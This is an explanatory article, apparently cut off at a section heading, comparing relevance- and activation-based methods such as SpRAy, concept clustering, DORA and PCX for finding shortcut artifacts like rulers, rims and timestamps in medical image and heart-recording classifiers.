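# Comparing methods for detecting shortcut learning in image and signal classifiers

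## Shortcuts, artifacts and how a detection method is tested

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets correct answers on its training data by using a cue unrelated to the task. It mostly concerns classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs or heart recordings into classes. The *shortcut* is the decision rule the model has learned, and the *artifact* is the cue on which the rule depends. Many researchers call shortcut learning Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to solve arithmetic problems but was responding to its questioners' faces.

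*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a well-known case from radiology. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, the model could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital alone. The token is the artifact, and predicting pneumonia from the hospital is the shortcut.

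*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a shortcut as a model basing its decisions on a spurious correlation, so an artifact in the data is not a shortcut by itself. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to an input feature that is irrelevant to the task. Some spurious correlations exist in the world. For example, water birds appear against water more often than land birds do. Others come from how people collected the data, for instance if only the pictures of one class bear a photographer's signature.

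### Why test accuracy hides a shortcut

Developers normally split their data at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then contain the same artifacts in the same proportions, so a rule that relies on an artifact scores as well on the test set as on the training set.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two classes: shape, number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and position. All three work equally well on similar images, so a test on such images can't show which rule a network has learned. A small fully connected network trained on this dataset did very well on such a test but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because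 it had learned to classify them by position.

The same thing happens with real data, and it affects the choice of model as well as the final score. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation data, which developers use to choose between models, often share the spurious correlation too, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers for *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, examined 37 of them closely, and concluded that most machine-learning studies in the field neither report nor test for shortcut learning.

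### Heatmaps and latent relevance

Testing a model on data from a new hospital would expose many shortcuts, but such data are often unavailable. Most auditing methods therefore examine how the model arrives at its predictions. They usually start from *heatmaps*, which show how much each pixel of an image or time step of a signal contributed to one prediction.

One common way to compute a heatmap is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The procedure starts from the model's output for a class, say the score for melanoma, and treats that number as the total relevance to hand out. It then works backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

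relevance passed from j to i = (contribution of i to j ÷ sum of all contributions to j) × relevance of j

If a neuron with relevance 6 received a contribution of 2 from one neuron and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. A neuron that feeds several others receives the sum of what they pass back. Each neuron passes back all its relevance, so the relevances in every layer sum to the original output, and the last step spreads that output over the pixels. A pixel can also receive negative relevance, which means it counted against the class.

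A single heatmap has limited value for an audit. Delzer and Bender note that not every input contains the artifact, so a model may produce many sensible-looking heatmaps and still depend on a shortcut for other inputs. Overlapping cues, such as background texture and a colour cast, are also very hard to tell apart in a heatmap.

LRP computes more than the heatmap, however. On its way to the pixels it assigns a relevance to every neuron in every layer, and this *latent relevance* measures how much an internal feature contributed to the prediction. In an image network each channel of a layer yields a small grid of values, one per image region. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, a comparison of several auditing methods on medical data, keep only the largest value in each grid. The result is a plain table with one row per sample and one column per neuron. An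 invented example with three skin images:

| | Neuron 1 (lesion edge) | Neuron 2 (pigment) | Neuron 3 (ruler marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Image B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Image C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

An auditor can compare either the rows or the columns of this table. Comparing rows shows which samples the model handles alike. Images A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 would mean identical proportions), while A and C have only 0.20, so C falls outside the group. Comparing columns shows which neurons the model uses alike. Neurons 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.98, while neuron 3 has a similarity of at most 0.26 to either. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters the rows, or the heatmaps themselves, while concept clustering groups the columns. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) also starts from the rows, but fits a statistical mixture model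 to them and describes each component by typical samples and the neurons that matter most for them.

In a real audit the columns have no names, so people work out what a neuron responds to by looking at the images that activate it most, or for which it has the highest relevance.

### Concepts, concept activation vectors and the bias score

In this literature, a *concept* is a feature that the model has learned, such as a ruler, a band-aid or a bluish tint. Researchers represent a concept either as a single neuron, which is simplest, or as a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. They use directions because neurons and concepts often don't match one to one. Several neurons may respond to the same thing, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

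The *concept activation vector* (CAV) is such a direction. To obtain one, an auditor collects some samples with the concept and some without it, records the activations of a chosen layer for each, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The weights of that classifier form the CAV. Pahde and colleagues then define a *bias score* for any sample x:

s(x) = h · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of activations that x produces in the layer, h is the CAV, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The score is the activation projected onto the CAV. Samples with high scores are more likely to contain the artifact, so an auditor can rank a whole dataset by score and inspect the highest-scoring samples first.

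The vector can be taken from the classifier's weights, which predict well whether a concept is present, but other signals in the data can tilt them away from the concept's true direction. For work that needs the direction itself, such as removing an artifact's influence from a model, Pahde and colleagues prefer a pattern-CAV, which is the covariance between activations and concept labels divided by the variance of the labels. With yes-or-no labels, this equals the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Delzer and Bender add that all samples for the fit should normally come from one class. If most images with rulers show melanomas and most images without rulers show benign lesions, the vector will mix "ruler" with "melanoma".

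Both kinds of CAV need labelled examples, so someone must find the artifact before a CAV can be used to detect it in thousands of other images.

### Location and frequency

Whether a method detects an artifact depends a good deal on where the artifact is and how many samples of the class contain it.

A ruler or a timestamp occupies a definite patch of the image, and Pahde and colleagues call such artifacts localizable. A shift in brightness or colour, which a different scanner might cause, affects every pixel. This difference matters most for methods that compare heatmaps, because two heatmaps look alike only if the relevance falls in similar places. These methods can miss even a localizable artifact if its position changes from image to image, as a ruler's does.

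An artifact's frequency matters because many audits search for outliers, meaning samples or neurons that differ from most others, an approach that assumes the shortcut is an exception. If half of a class carries the artifact, relying on it is ordinary behaviour for that class. Pahde and colleagues warn that a dominant artifact may not appear as an outlier, and they call such cases inlier behaviour. Frequency is probably only part of what makes an artifact dominant, though, because their dominant examples include a timestamp that they had placed in just 10% of one class.

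### Four medical datasets with planted artifacts

Testing an auditing method requires a model whose shortcut is already known. Pahde and colleagues produced such models by planting artifacts in some samples of exactly one class in each of four public datasets, then training classifiers on the altered data. The datasets also contain natural artifacts, which come from routine medical work.

| Dataset and task | Samples | Planted artifact | Class and share affected | Natural artifacts |
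|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019: eight types of skin lesion | 25,331 | Microscope rim (black circle around the image) | Melanoma, 20% | Ruler, band-aid, skin marker, reflection |
| HyperKvasir: endoscopy images with or without disease | 10,662 | Timestamp | Disease, 10% | Insertion tube |
| CheXpert (subset): chest X-rays with or without an enlarged heart | 28,878 | Raised brightness | Enlarged heart, 10% | Pacemaker |
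| PTB-XL: heart recordings, 23 conditions | 21,837 | Static noise in the first second of one lead | Left ventricular hypertrophy, 50% | None studied |

A lead is one of the twelve channels of a heart recording, and left ventricular hypertrophy is a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. One sentence in the paper's appendix gives brightness as the artifact planted in the skin images, but in its dataset table and experiments the artifact is the microscope rim.

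The planted artifacts imitate ones that occur in practice. *DermArtifactDB*, a dataset of artifact labels for public collections of skin images, has categories for dark corners (caused by the dermatoscope's round lens), hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and adhesive patches. But when Pahde and colleagues ranked the unaltered skin and endoscopy images by bias score, the images near the top contained natural artifacts that resembled the planted ones, so the samples treated as clean were not entirely free of artifacts.

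The image classifiers were VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), and the classifier for the heart recordings was a one-dimensional variant of ResNet50. In each case, 80% of the data was used for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

Planting an artifact does not guarantee that the model will use it. To check, Pahde and colleagues tested each model on a clean test set and on an *attacked test set*, in which they added the artifact to every sample of every class. A model that ignores the artifact should do equally well on both. They also reported how often the model wrongly assigned samples from other classes to the class in which they planted the artifact (the false positive rate for that class).

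| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | False positives, clean | False positives, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | VGG16 | 85% | 25% | 4% | 88% |
| | ResNet50 | 87% | 28% | 2% | 85% |
| | ViT | 81% | 27% | 4% | 85% |
| HyperKvasir | VGG16 | 97% | 68% | 2% | 39% |
| | ResNet50 | 97% | 60% | 2% | 48% |
| | ViT | 93% | 42% | 1% | 70% |
| CheXpert | VGG16 | 83% | 52% | 7% | 58% |
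| | ResNet50 | 81% | 42% | 9% | 73% |
| | ViT | 80% | 25% | 12% | 97% |
| PTB-XL | XResNet1d50 | 96% | 94% | 0% | 43% |

All ten models had picked up the planted cue. For the heart-recording model, the false positive rate is a better guide to this than accuracy, which falls by only two points. The accuracy figure most likely counts each of the 23 conditions separately and averages the results, so 43 extra points of error on one condition would lower it by a little under two points.

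Testing on images without the planted artifact also barely revealed the shortcut. On clean skin images, ResNet50 reached 88% when trained on the original images and 87% when trained on the altered ones. On clean endoscopy images, it reached 97% both times. When the rim is missing, the model can still use the lesion, so the shortcut does harm only when the rim appears on a harmless mole.

This check does not account for the effect of unfamiliar input. A black rim or a brighter X-ray might disturb any model, even one trained without the artifact. Attacked-set results for the models trained on the original data would have measured that effect, but Pahde and colleagues do not report any. The omission hardly matters for the skin images, because general confusion among eight classes would not cause 85% of the other lesions to be classified as melanoma. In the two-class datasets, every error falls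 into the one remaining class, so some of the drop could come from unfamiliarity.

Natural artifacts provide a weaker test. Other researchers had already labelled which skin images contain rulers or band-aids and which X-rays contain pacemakers, but those labels don't show whether the model uses these artifacts. If a method finds no sign that the model uses the pacemaker, either the method missed the shortcut or the model hardly relied on it.

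### What counts as detection

Pahde and colleagues conclude that their audits detected all the artifacts they considered, though not with every method. Detection in this sense is a judgement by eye. An algorithm computes the distances between all the samples, or all the neurons, and draws them as points on a flat map where neighbours behave alike. People look for groups of points that stand apart, open the images behind each group, and decide what those images have in common. The comparison includes no detection rate, no readers who were unaware of the artifact, and no count of the other groups that a reader would have had to examine and dismiss. (The bias scores do come with accuracy figures, but those measure how well a CAV retrieves an artifact that somebody has already labelled.)

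Finding an artifact on these maps was easier for the people who read them because they knew what they were looking for. Experimenters who planted an artifact have a list of the affected samples and can colour those points on the map, which makes obvious a loose group that nobody would have noticed if every point were grey. An auditor of a hospital's model has no such list. A group that stands apart may also be legitimate, since a model can have a medically valid way of recognising a disease that it seldom needs, and Pahde and colleagues say that telling such a group from an artifact often takes an expert in the field. A success in their experiments is therefore evidence that the artifact leaves a visible trace in the model's explanations, but much weaker evidence that someone who didn't know about the artifact would have noticed it. Failures are stronger evidence, because if people who know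 the artifact cannot see it on the map, an auditor without that knowledge has little chance of finding it.

They also ran their audits one class at a time, for example on melanoma images alone. The strongest differences in a table of latent relevances are usually between classes, because a model uses different features for a melanoma than for a mole. A map of all the samples would therefore mostly reproduce the class labels. Within a single class, the remaining differences reflect the ways the model reaches the same answer, including any that rely on an artifact. Auditing by class also suits artifacts that are informative for one class but irrelevant for another.

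The experimenters knew which class's maps to check for the planted artifacts. Someone auditing for unknown artifacts would have to check the maps for every class, eight sets for the skin model and 23 for the heart recordings, and more if the first choice of layer was poor.

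## Rulers, band-aids and microscope rims in skin images: clustering samples and clustering concepts

ISIC2019, the collection of skin lesion images, contains more kinds of artifact than the other three medical datasets. Pahde and colleagues audited a ResNet50 classifier of these images in several ways and did not find the same artifacts each time.

### How much the models rely on each artifact

The ResNet50 almost certainly learned the planted microscope rim, because its accuracy fell from 87% to 28% on the attacked test set and about 55% of the relevance in its heatmaps was on the rim region. An audit of this model that does not reveal the rim has therefore missed a real shortcut.

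Rulers, band-aids, ink marks and reflections were in the original images, and Pahde and colleagues did not test whether adding them changes the ResNet50's predictions. Some evidence comes from *Reveal to Revise*, in which Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) tested a different network, a VGG-16. They cut three of these types of artifact out of images and pasted them onto test images. They then retrained the network's last layer with a penalty for using the artifacts and repeated the test.

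| Pasted artifact | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, artifact pasted in | Same, after correction | Relevance on artifact, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin marker (ink) | 80.1% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 18.4%, 14.6% |
| Band-aid | 80.1% | 71.5% | 74.5% | 45.5%, 15.7% |
| Ruler | 80.1% | 68.7% | 71.8% | 24.2%, 8.5% |

Accuracy drops by 8 to 11 points, but a pasted band-aid may cover the lesion, which would make any model do worse. Training a model to ignore band-aids cannot restore a lesion that a band-aid hides, so the three points regained for each of band-aids and rulers most likely reflect reliance on them. Reliance could explain more of the drop, because the retraining changed only one layer and some relevance stayed on the artifacts. The gain for ink marks was only 0.6 points, which is weak evidence of reliance.

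Even the full drops are small compared with the effect of a planted artifact. In the same 2023 experiments, Pahde and colleagues inserted a short text into 10% of the melanoma images used to train a VGG-16. The model's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 19.1% when every test image had the text. Natural artifacts are probably weaker cues, which makes them a harder test for an audit. It is also an assumption that the ResNet50 uses them as the VGG-16 does.

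### Reading one table by rows and by columns

Latent SpRAy compares the rows of the latent relevance table, which stand for images, and concept clustering compares its columns, which stand for neurons. Pahde and colleagues calculated the relevances for the skin images after the third of ResNet50's four blocks of layers.

They measure how far apart two rows are, or two columns, by the cosine distance:

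d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two lists of numbers, u · v is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance is 0 if the lists have the same proportions and 1 if u · v is 0, as when no entry is nonzero in both lists. The overall size of the lists doesn't affect the distance. This suits the rows because LRP divides up the model's output score, so a confident prediction tends to have larger relevances everywhere.

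Comparing the rows, one for each of n images, gives an n × n matrix of distances. Comparing the columns, one for each of m neurons, gives an m × m matrix. Adding images enlarges only the first matrix.

An embedding algorithm such as UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) or t-SNE then turns the distances into a two-dimensional map. Both are designed to keep close neighbours close but preserve long distances less accurately, so the gap around an isolated group is a poor measure of how different the group is.

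Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, added a step before the map when they extended SpRAy to large datasets. They link similar samples into a network and compute the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links (the graph Laplacian). Each eigenvector gives every sample one coordinate, and samples with many links among themselves get similar coordinates. They use these coordinates for both the clustering and the map, so the groups visible on the map correspond closely to the computed clusters.

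They also rank the classes, so that people know where to look first. For each class they try several clusterings and calculate how well each one separates, by comparing the scatter between clusters with the scatter inside them. The average is the class's score:

τ = (sum of the separabilities of all clusterings) ÷ (number of clusterings)

A high τ means that part of the class is clearly separate from the rest. With eight skin classes, an auditor can open every map, but the ranking saves a lot of work on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes.

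For the last step, people can find the outliers with an algorithm such as Local Outlier Factor instead of judging the map by eye. It compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its nearest neighbours. An ordinary point scores about 1, and a point in a much sparser area than its neighbours scores well above 1. The algorithm can miss a compact group. If it uses 20 neighbours and a group of 30 neurons all respond to the rim, each of them has its 20 nearest neighbours inside the group and scores about 1, although a person would notice the isolated group on the map.

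### A worked example

In an invented example, an audit covers five melanoma images (A to E) and three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to features of the lesion, and neuron 3 responds to ink from a skin marker. Only images D and E contain ink.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Image B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Image C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Image D (ink) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
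| Image E (ink) | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Multiplying the rows for images A and B entry by entry and adding the products gives 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 16. Both rows have length √20, so the cosine similarity is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 and the distance is 0.20. The other pairs of clean images are even closer. A clean image and an ink image have a similarity of at most 0.27, so they are at least 0.73 apart. D and E are identical. On a map, A, B and C would form one group and D and E another.

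The columns lead to the same artifact. Neurons 1 and 2 have a similarity of 27 ÷ 31 = 0.87, but neuron 3 has a similarity of only 0.25 to each of them.

The two readings can also disagree. If the two fives were 0.05, the model would hardly use the ink. Column 3 would keep its proportions, so neuron 3 would still have a similarity of 0.25 with the others and stand apart from them. But the ink images would have similarities of 0.95 or more with the clean ones and would no longer form a separate group. Concept clustering with the cosine distance can therefore single out a neuron that barely affects any prediction, so an auditor should check the size of its relevances before calling it a shortcut.

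### DORA compares what neurons respond to

DORA (Data-agnostic Representation Analysis; Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) also looks for unusual neurons, but it uses activations instead of relevances. It first collects the inputs that each neuron responds to most strongly. To collect n real images, it divides a dataset into n blocks and takes the top image from each, so that one odd image does not determine what the neuron appears to mean. It can also use synthetic images, which an optimiser creates by starting from random noise and changing the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation.

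They then check how the neurons respond to each other's preferred inputs. For neurons i and j, they form two pairs of numbers:

- r(ij): the average activations of i and of j on the preferred inputs of i
- r(ji): the average activations of i and of j on the preferred inputs of j

The distance between the neurons depends on the angle between the two pairs:

distance = √(1 − cos(r(ij), r(ji))) ÷ √2

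If each neuron has an average activation of 10 on its own preferred inputs and 8 on the other's, the pairs are (10, 8) and (8, 10), their cosine is 0.98 and the distance is 0.11. If neither responds to the other's inputs, the pairs are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the distance is 0.71. A layer-wise version takes each neuron's preferred inputs, lists the average activation of every neuron in the layer on them, and computes the distance between these longer lists.

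The synthetic version needs no data, which helps when the training set is secret or lacks the relevant images. Bykov and colleagues use the name DORA only for this version. Pahde and colleagues use it more loosely and do not make clear whether they used real or synthetic inputs for the skin model.

DORA's distance compares neurons by their preferred inputs, so it doesn't show whether the model uses a neuron to recognise melanoma. A neuron that responds to rulers has the same preferred inputs whether its output raises the melanoma score, lowers it, or barely affects it. Relevance-based concept clustering is closer to what an auditor needs, because it treats two neurons as similar only if they contribute to the same predictions.

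The success of the outlier step also depends on which algorithm is used with each kind of distance. Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then tried to pick out the ten digit classes' outputs from the distances alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Local Outlier Factor scored 0.96 with the layer-wise distance on real images but only 0.53 with a distance based on the correlation between activations. A one-class support vector machine scored 0.67 with the layer-wise distance and 1.00 with the correlation-based one. This was an easy test, because white digits on black stand out far more among photographs than a ruler does among skin images.

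### What stood apart in the skin images

In the main comparison, Pahde and colleagues clustered heatmaps of melanoma images. Images with a black rim formed separate groups, but those with rulers were scattered throughout. When the researchers clustered the latent relevances instead, both kinds of image formed groups, and the rim group was more varied than the one from the heatmaps.

Clustering heatmaps fails for rulers because they appear in different places. If we divide each heatmap into left edge, lesion and right edge, an image with a ruler on the left might have relevances (5, 1, 0), one with a ruler on the right (0, 1, 5), and one with no ruler (0, 5, 0). The two ruler images are less similar to each other (cosine similarity 0.04) than either is to the clean image (0.20). Latent relevance avoids this problem because a ruler neuron can respond to a ruler anywhere, and keeping just the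 largest value in each channel discards the position. Heatmaps do match for microscope rims, which lie in much the same place in every image.

Both DORA and relevance-based concept clustering singled out neurons that respond to rulers. DORA also singled out neurons that respond to white hair, while the relevance-based method singled out neurons that respond to a bluish tint. This difference is consistent with what the two distances measure, since a hair neuron may respond most strongly to very unusual inputs without contributing much to melanoma predictions. Nobody has tested that explanation on this model.

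The rim in this comparison may not be the planted one. Pahde and colleagues describe it as a black circle that comes from microscopes, and ISIC2019 naturally contains such circles. They also report the same two concepts, ruler and bluish tint, among their results for real-world artifacts, which suggests that they used the model trained on unaltered images. If so, the comparison shows that heatmap clustering can isolate a rim, but the 87% and 28% come from a different model.

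They separately audited the model trained with planted rims, using latent relevances, and the table below includes those results. The table also covers two harmless classes, melanocytic nevus (a common mole) and benign keratosis (a growth of the outer skin).

| Images audited | Groups of images that stood apart (latent SpRAy) | Neurons that stood apart (concept clustering) |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Ruler, black rim | Ruler, bluish tint |
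| Melanoma, with planted rims | Planted rim, another kind of black circle | Black border (a large set of neurons) |
| Melanocytic nevus | Band-aid | Ruler, band-aid, white hair or lines |
| Benign keratosis | Reflection, skin marker | Reflection, ruler |

Clustering samples and clustering concepts both made the planted microscope rim easy to see, as expected for such a strong cue. PCX, which splits a class into sub-strategies, also produced one that relied on the rim and, for moles, one that relied on red skin.

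The band-aid result matters most for patients. In ISIC2019, band-aids occur only in images of moles, so a model that treats a band-aid as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a melanoma next to a band-aid.

The ruler is harder to interpret. Exactly the same ruler neurons stood apart from the others for melanoma and benign keratosis, so the model appears to use one internal ruler detector for both. A cue that contributes to both classes can't distinguish them by itself. It might still help distinguish either class from moles, or work in combination with other features, but the maps alone can't show whether it does.

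A method may still have found an artifact that is missing from its cell of the table, because Pahde and colleagues highlighted only some of the groups on each map and did not check every artifact against every method. For instance, skin marker is missing from the neurons listed for benign keratosis, but they do not say they looked for it there. Rulers in the heatmaps are an exception, since Pahde and colleagues marked the affected images and found no group. All these maps come from the ResNet50, so they do not show whether the results carry over to the VGG16 or the vision transformer.

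In *Reveal to Revise*, latent SpRAy again put images with band-aids into an isolated group, this time for the earlier VGG-16. After the retraining reduced the network's reliance on band-aids, these images no longer formed a separate group, although the band-aids were still in them. This is good evidence that the group reflected how the network used the band-aids, because a group that only reflected their presence should have remained.

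The same paper describes a shortcut in networks that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their hands. Radiologists place a lead "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body, and because the images had been scaled to make all hands a similar size, the letter looked larger beside a younger child's hand. Pahde and colleagues discovered that networks used the "L" by inspecting neurons one by one, but they found no matching SpRAy cluster. The letter's size changes gradually with age, which may explain why its use did not split the images into separate groups. Because they did not cluster the neurons, the case supports examining neurons in general more than it supports concept clustering.

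### An outlier can be good medicine

Outlier detection measures only rarity, so it can also flag images or neurons that reflect a rare but valid medical sign the model has learned.

Bykov and colleagues encountered this problem with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their outlier step selected six of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. The most extreme responded to white images and backgrounds, which is odd for such a late layer. The other five appeared to detect rare but natural concepts, and the researchers could not conclude that any of these was undesirable. Most of the neurons flagged in that layer were therefore probably false positives.

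Clustering is usually defended as a way to choose what experts should look at before they decide, and inspecting six neurons is certainly better than inspecting 2,048. The decision is easy for a ruler or a band-aid, since neither is part of the skin, but much harder for a bluish tint, white hair or red skin. Pahde and colleagues treat the bluish tint as an artifact, yet they also point out that certain colour patterns do indicate particular lesions, and that a model may entangle those patterns with natural differences in skin tone. An expert glancing at the images with the highest relevance could not reliably tell a camera's colour cast from a colour in the lesion.

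When one neuron of an ImageNet classifier seemed to respond to Chinese characters, Bykov and colleagues added random characters to ordinary images and measured how well the neuron's activation separated the altered images from the originals. It scored 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. They also fed the network synthetic images that strongly activate this neuron and its neighbours. The network mostly predicted a handful of classes, including "carton", which other researchers had already linked to Chinese watermarks. These tests establish what the neuron detects and which classes it may favour. Pasting the artifact into test images, as with the rulers and band-aids, also measures the harm it causes.

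An unusual neuron can also be left over from earlier training. Bykov and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, retrained all its layers on chest X-rays, and tested a neuron that detected Latin text. Its score for detecting text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, and it remained an outlier. The skin classifiers of Pahde and colleagues also started from networks trained on ImageNet, so DORA could flag a neuron in them that has little to do with skin. Such a neuron is a risk if new images trigger it, but its presence does not show that the model learned a shortcut from the skin data.

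### Concept clustering needs redundant neurons

Another objection applies only to clustering the columns. Pahde and colleagues state that their concept clustering assumes a network with more neurons than it needs, so that several neurons represent the same thing. Without this redundancy, the columns don't form a cluster from which an outlier could be distinguished. If three neurons have the columns (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), the columns are all equally far apart, so their distances don't show which neuron responds to ink.

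Large networks do seem to be redundant in practice. Bykov and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of the Chinese-character neuron also responded to Chinese characters, and that two other networks contained similar groups. In the skin model, a large set of neurons responded to the border of the planted rim. The assumption also requires less than it first appears to, because only the valid concepts need to be redundant. In the worked example, a single ink neuron stood out because the two lesion neurons resembled each other.

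Conversely, Bykov and colleagues warn that DORA may miss an undesired behaviour if a large part of the layer has learned it, because it is then no longer unusual. Detection also depends on the outlier threshold. In one ImageNet network, the neuron for Latin text was not among the most unusual 1% of neurons and appeared only when they widened the selection to 3.5%.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things also cause difficulty. Suppose neuron 3 in the worked example also responds to pigment, so its relevance is 3 in each clean image and still 5 in the two with ink. Its similarity to the other neurons rises from 0.25 to 0.76, close to their 0.87 similarity with each other, so it would be easy to overlook. The images keep a little more structure. The two ink images are still identical to each other, but their distance from the clean images falls from at least 0.73 to at most 0.25.

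One way around this is to cluster directions in activation space instead of single neurons. Pahde and colleagues note that their method extends easily to directions, and they suggest using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, ideally with one meaning each. They did not try this on the skin images. It may also make outliers harder to spot, because concept clustering relies on near-duplicates to reveal them, and more cleanly separated features include fewer near-duplicates.

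## Timestamps and insertion tubes in endoscopy images: finding prediction sub-strategies

Doctors use an endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, to look inside the digestive tract. The endoscopy image dataset HyperKvasir has 23 kinds of finding, which Pahde and colleagues merged into two classes. The "disease" class contains 14 findings, including polyps, haemorrhoids and several grades of ulcerative colitis. The "no disease" class contains the other nine, such as normal views of the stomach's outlet and images that show how clean the bowel is.

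No single visual sign identifies every image in a class like this, so a model has to learn several ways to recognize it. Most of these sub-strategies will be medically valid. If one relies on an artifact, the images it applies to may form a large group like the others, which a search for outliers can easily miss.

The dataset contains two artifacts. The insertion tube, the shaft of the endoscope itself, appears mainly in images without disease. Pahde and colleagues planted the second artifact, a timestamp, in 10% of the disease images. They looked for both with PCX, latent SpRAy and concept clustering. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) designed PCX to describe all the main ways a model predicts a class, including the most common ones.

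### How PCX describes a class

PCX starts from the rows of the latent relevance table, computed for the training images of one class at a layer the auditor picks.

Dreyer and colleagues sum each channel's relevances over all image regions to get one number per channel, while Pahde and colleagues describe PCX as using the largest value. The choice could affect which artifacts show up, because a sum favours features that cover much of the image, while a maximum favours features that are strong in one place, such as a line of text. Dreyer and colleagues then divide each number by the sum of the absolute values in its row so that it can be read as a percentage.

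Each image is now a list of numbers, ν, which can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. PCX assumes that the points of a class form several clouds, and fits a Gaussian mixture model to them:

p(ν) = λ₁ N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂ N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + … + λ_K N(ν; μ_K, Σ_K)

K is the number of clouds, which the auditor sets in advance. N is the bell-shaped normal distribution in many dimensions. For cloud i, μᵢ is the centre (the average of its lists of relevances) and Σᵢ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each neuron's relevance varies and which neurons' relevances vary together. The weight λᵢ is the cloud's share of the class, and the weights add up to 1.

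Each centre μᵢ is a *prototype*. It is an average and may not match any real image exactly, so Dreyer and colleagues illustrate it with the training images closest to it. They also roughly estimate how common the sub-strategy is by counting the training images that are closer to this prototype than to any other.

The auditor then reads a table with one column per prototype and one row per neuron. Each cell holds the neuron's average relevance for that prototype. To keep the table readable, Dreyer and colleagues include only the two most relevant neurons of each prototype. Beside each row they place the images for which that neuron had the highest relevance, with the irrelevant parts masked out. If a prototype's images all contain a timestamp and its top neurons respond to printed digits, the auditor has found a likely shortcut.

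### Scoring a new prediction

The same mixture can rate predictions on new images. The density of a single cloud is

N(ν; μ, Σ) = exp(−½ (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ)) ÷ √((2π)ⁿ det Σ)

where n is the number of neurons. The expression in the exponent measures how far the new image lies from the prototype, relative to the normal spread of the cloud. The logarithm of the whole mixture, log p(ν), is the class likelihood, and a low value means that the model has reached its answer in an unusual way. To find the sub-strategy behind a prediction, PCX picks the prototype with the highest density. It leaves out the weights λ at this point, so a rare sub-strategy has the same chance of selection as a common one.

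Subtracting the prototype from the new image, ν − μ, shows what is unusual about the prediction. A large positive entry marks a neuron the model used more than normal, and a large negative entry marks one it used less.

Suppose, in an invented example, that we follow just two neurons in a model that detects disease. One responds to inflamed tissue and the other to a timestamp. The mixture has two prototypes:

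| | Weight | Tissue neuron | Timestamp neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Prototype B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In each cloud, the two neurons vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new image has relevances of 0.3 for tissue and 0.5 for the timestamp. It lies 3 standard deviations from prototype A on the tissue neuron and 5 on the timestamp neuron, so the exponent is −½ × (9 + 25) = −17. It lies 1 standard deviation from prototype B on each neuron, so the exponent is −½ × (1 + 1) = −1. PCX therefore assigns the image to B. Compared with A, the model used the tissue neuron less (−0.3) and the timestamp neuron more (+0.5).

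The class likelihood of this image is −0.5, a little below the 1.7 of an image one standard deviation from A on each neuron. If the mixture contained only prototype A, the likelihood would be −14.2, and the image would be an extreme outlier. Adding prototype B makes the image look almost normal, although the model still relies on a timestamp.

A high likelihood therefore means that a prediction is typical of the model, but the prediction may still be medically unsound. Dreyer and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested whether PCX could recognise images from unrelated datasets. PCX accepted a blurred photograph from a collection of scenes as an ordinary "Windsor tie", because many of the training images for that class had a low resolution and the model had learned to associate blur with ties. Dreyer and colleagues propose that people examine the prototypes first, after which PCX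 can check new predictions automatically. The automatic step is only safe if somebody has noticed and marked the bad prototypes.

### Why PCX can reveal a common shortcut

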